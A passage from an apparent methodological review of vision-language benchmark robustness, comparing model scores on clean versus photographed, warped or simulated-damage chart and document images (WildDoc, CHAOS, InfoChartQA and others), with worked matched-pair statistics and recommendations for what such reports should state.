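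This design cannot show which feature of the photographs lowered the scores, because each photo combines a location, lighting, an angle and a paper condition. In the preprint's breakdown of the losses, photographed screens were much easier than damaged paper. GPT-4o lost 9.1 points on screens and 34.7 on bent pages. But the photos in one group may also have had worse light or a steeper angle than those in the other.

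Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested each condition separately in *Real5-OmniDocBench*. They took the 1,355 pages of an existing test, in which a model converts a page into structured text, and made five versions of each: scanned, warped, photographed from a screen, badly lit and tilted. GPT-5.2 scored 84.4 out of 100 on the scans and 75.0 on the tilted pages, while Gemini 3 Pro scored between 88.9 and 89.5 on all five versions. Newer models' scores may therefore drop much less on photographs than those of the models in WildDoc did, although converting a page is a different task from answering a question about a chart.

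*DocPTBench* (2025) tests models on each page as the original file, as a photograph, and as a photograph that software has flattened. If flattening restores most of the score lost on the photograph, the page's distorted shape was the main problem; otherwise, blur or lighting is a likelier cause.

### Simulated damage

Software can damage an image in one way at a time and in measured amounts. *CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies ten kinds of damage to ChartQA's charts: defocus, motion blur, warping, shifting and rotation, thickened ink, thinned ink, objects covering part of the chart, fading, speckles and a paper texture. It also changes the wording of the questions in five ways, such as swapping letters.

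They used 42 volunteers to decide how strong the damage should be. Each volunteer started with a chart damaged at the highest of ten levels and moved to milder levels until they could read it and answer a question. Moured and colleagues then set three levels for each kind of damage:

- "Easy" is the strongest damage at which at least 90% of the volunteers had succeeded by that point.
- "Middle" is the level at which the largest number succeeded.
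- "Hard" is the strongest damage at which at least one volunteer succeeded.

For warping, these were levels 3, 5 and 9. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the 13 models, averaged over the ten kinds of damage.

| Model | Clean | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.8 | 85.5 | 75.2 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 45.5 |
| TinyChart | 83.6 | 77.9 | 57.5 | 28.5 |
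| ChartInstruct | 66.6 | 38.4 | 27.4 | 16.6 |

The easy column is the fairest test of the models, because nearly all the volunteers could read charts with that much damage. The hard column is much weaker evidence of a problem specific to models, since most people failed there too, and shifting a chart can push the answer out of the image. When Moured and colleagues replaced the charts with black images, four models still scored between 8% and 18%, so ChartInstruct's 16.6% in the hard column may come almost entirely from guessing.

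Moured and colleagues conclude that models lose at least 4% even on easy damage, but Qwen2.5-VL lost only 2.3 points and GPT-4o 2.6. Models trained specifically on charts lost the most on average, which the team attributes partly to their reliance on generated training charts. That may be right, but it doesn't fit all five chart models, since three lost 28 to 32 points on easy damage while TinyChart and ChartMoE lost about six.

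GPT-4o's clean score is also a reason for caution about WildDoc, because it is 14 points lower here than in WildDoc's table, even though both scores are for ChartQA's original charts. Moured and colleagues note that the usual marking rule can count a correct answer as wrong if it comes in a long reply. Differences in prompts and marking could therefore change scores by as much as many of the gaps that cross-checks are meant to measure.

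CHAOS also combines the results into a robustness score. With accuracy written as a fraction, the score for one level of damage is

R = 1 − (1 − *A*ₓ) / ((*A*ₓ / *A*_clean)² + 1 / *A*_clean)

where *A*_clean is accuracy on clean charts and *A*ₓ is accuracy on damaged ones. The paper states that R is 1 when a model loses nothing and 0 when it fails completely, but the formula doesn't do this. A model that scores 80% on both clean and damaged charts gets 0.91. A model that scores 30% on clean charts and zero on damaged ones gets 0.70, about the same as TinyChart's average for visual damage.

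Separate scores are easier to interpret than a combined one. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026), a similar test for images of text, reports a model's accuracy on clean images, the average share of that accuracy it keeps on damaged images, and the worst case. The worst case shows when a model copes with most kinds of damage but fails on one.

Simulations can also be too mild. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (Bondarenko and Nikitin, 2026) describes a system that answered questions about documents in a competition. It did well on clean pages but failed on the test pages, which were low-resolution scans with watermarks. Bondarenko and Nikitin then imitated those scans by lowering the resolution of clean pages and stamping them with a similar watermark. This reduced the system's accuracy by only seven points, from 82.5% to 75.6%, whereas its accuracy on the actual test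 scans was 17.6%. The test documents were also longer and had about four times as many blocks of text, so damage can't account for the whole difference.

### How many pairs does a comparison need?

Matched pairs also give more precise results than separate sets. Suppose that a model answers one question about each of 500 pairs, with these invented results:

| | Right on collected | Wrong on collected |
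|---|---|---|
| Right on generated | 340 | 60 |
| Wrong on generated | 35 | 65 |

The model gets 400 of the generated charts right (80%) and 375 of the collected ones (75%), a gap of five points. Only the 60 and the 35 affect the gap, because the other 405 pairs have the same result on both sides. If *b* and *c* are these two counts and *n* is the number of pairs, the standard error of the gap is

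√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(95 − 1.25) / 500 = 0.0194

or 1.9 points. The 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors either side, so it runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points.

McNemar's test can check whether the gap could be due to chance. If the two kinds of chart were equally hard for the model, each of the 95 mismatched pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The expected count on each side would be 47.5, with a standard deviation of √95 / 2, or 4.9. The observed 60 is 2.6 standard deviations above the expected count, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

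Detecting a two-point gap takes many more pairs. If 19% of pairs are mismatched, as in this example, about 1,800 pairs give a 95% interval that extends two points either side of the measured gap. That many pairs would detect a true two-point gap only about half the time, because the measured gap is smaller than the true one in about half of samples. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 3,700 pairs.

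With unrelated charts in the two sets, the same scores of 80% and 75% on 500 questions each would give a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 0.026

or 2.6 points, and a p-value of about 0.06. Detecting a two-point gap, such as 80% against 78%, with the same 80% chance would take about 6,500 questions in each set. Separate sets need more because a question's difficulty no longer cancels out, as it does within a pair. A larger sample also doesn't help if one set has harder questions. It only measures the wrong difference more precisely.

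These calculations assume one question per pair. InfoChartQA has nearly ten, and a model that misreads a chart's legend may get several of them wrong as a result. Treating its 55,091 questions as independent would therefore make the interval too narrow. One solution is to draw random samples of whole pairs, with all their questions, and measure how much the gap varies across samples.

### Harder images or weaker models?

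Even when the gap in scores is measured precisely, the collected images may be harder for any reader, or the model may have a particular weakness with them. Human scores on both sets help to separate these explanations. If people's scores drop as much as the model's, the images are harder or the answer key is worse, which seems to explain much of the drop in CRBench. If people's scores hold steady while the model's fall, the model has a particular weakness with the collected images.

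In InfoChartQA, o4-mini lost 15.2 points and people lost 0.9, so about 14 points are specific to the model. This subtraction can mislead when scores are close to 100, so it helps to compare error rates too. People's error rate rose from 3.7% to 4.7%, an increase of about a quarter, while o4-mini's rose from 5.4% to 20.6%, nearly four times as high. Both comparisons point to a weakness in the model.

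People have to answer the same questions as the models under the same marking rule, and the sample has to include the images on which the models did badly. WildDoc's human check doesn't meet the second condition for charts. Where the answer is a judgement, even a perfect model may score below 100%. In RealityBench, people disagreed about whether a photograph was adequate proof that a job had been done. Perrault and colleagues found that the best models did about as well as a single human rater.

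### A gap in level and a change in order

Models can score much lower on collected images and still rank in nearly the same order. Across the 20 models in InfoChartQA, scores average 15 points lower on infographics than on plain charts, but the rank correlation between the two is 0.98.

In WildDoc, both the models' scores and their ranking change when the charts are photographed. The rank correlation between original and photographed charts is 0.73 for all 20 models but 0.32 for the ten that did best on the originals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on the originals and eleventh on the photographs, while Doubao rose from third to first. If the marking is sound, the ranking on original charts would have been a poor guide for choosing a model to read photographed ones.

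Researchers sometimes report Pearson's correlation between the scores alongside the rank correlation. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) did so for text. It compared language models on questions that other models wrote from documents and questions that people wrote about the same documents. The rank correlation was 0.91 and Pearson's was 0.74. Neither figure measures how much higher the scores are on one set than on the other, so a report also needs to give the average difference.

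### What a report should state

A reader needs six kinds of information to judge whether a generated test carries over to real images:

- The generator and its version, including the plotting library or image model. The version made a large difference in Tan and colleagues' study.
- The source of the collected images, who chose them, and what they removed. Cui and colleagues, for example, used a group of models to flag photographs on which every model failed, then had people check these and retake the unreadable ones.
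- The number of images as well as questions. For matched pairs, this should include how many questions the model got right on only one side, since readers cannot calculate the standard error from the two accuracy scores alone.
- Human scores on both sets, with the number of people and questions.
- The rank correlation, the number of models and an interval. By a common approximation, the interval for WildDoc's 0.73 with 20 models runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. For the 0.64 among the best seven models on CRBench's bar charts, it runs from about −0.2 to 0.9.
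- Any training on similar images, whether from the same generator or from the same websites as the collected set. Without this information, Tonglet and colleagues' classifier would have looked like the best system for finding flaws. For commercial models, whose training data are mostly secret, the report should say that nobody outside the company can check.
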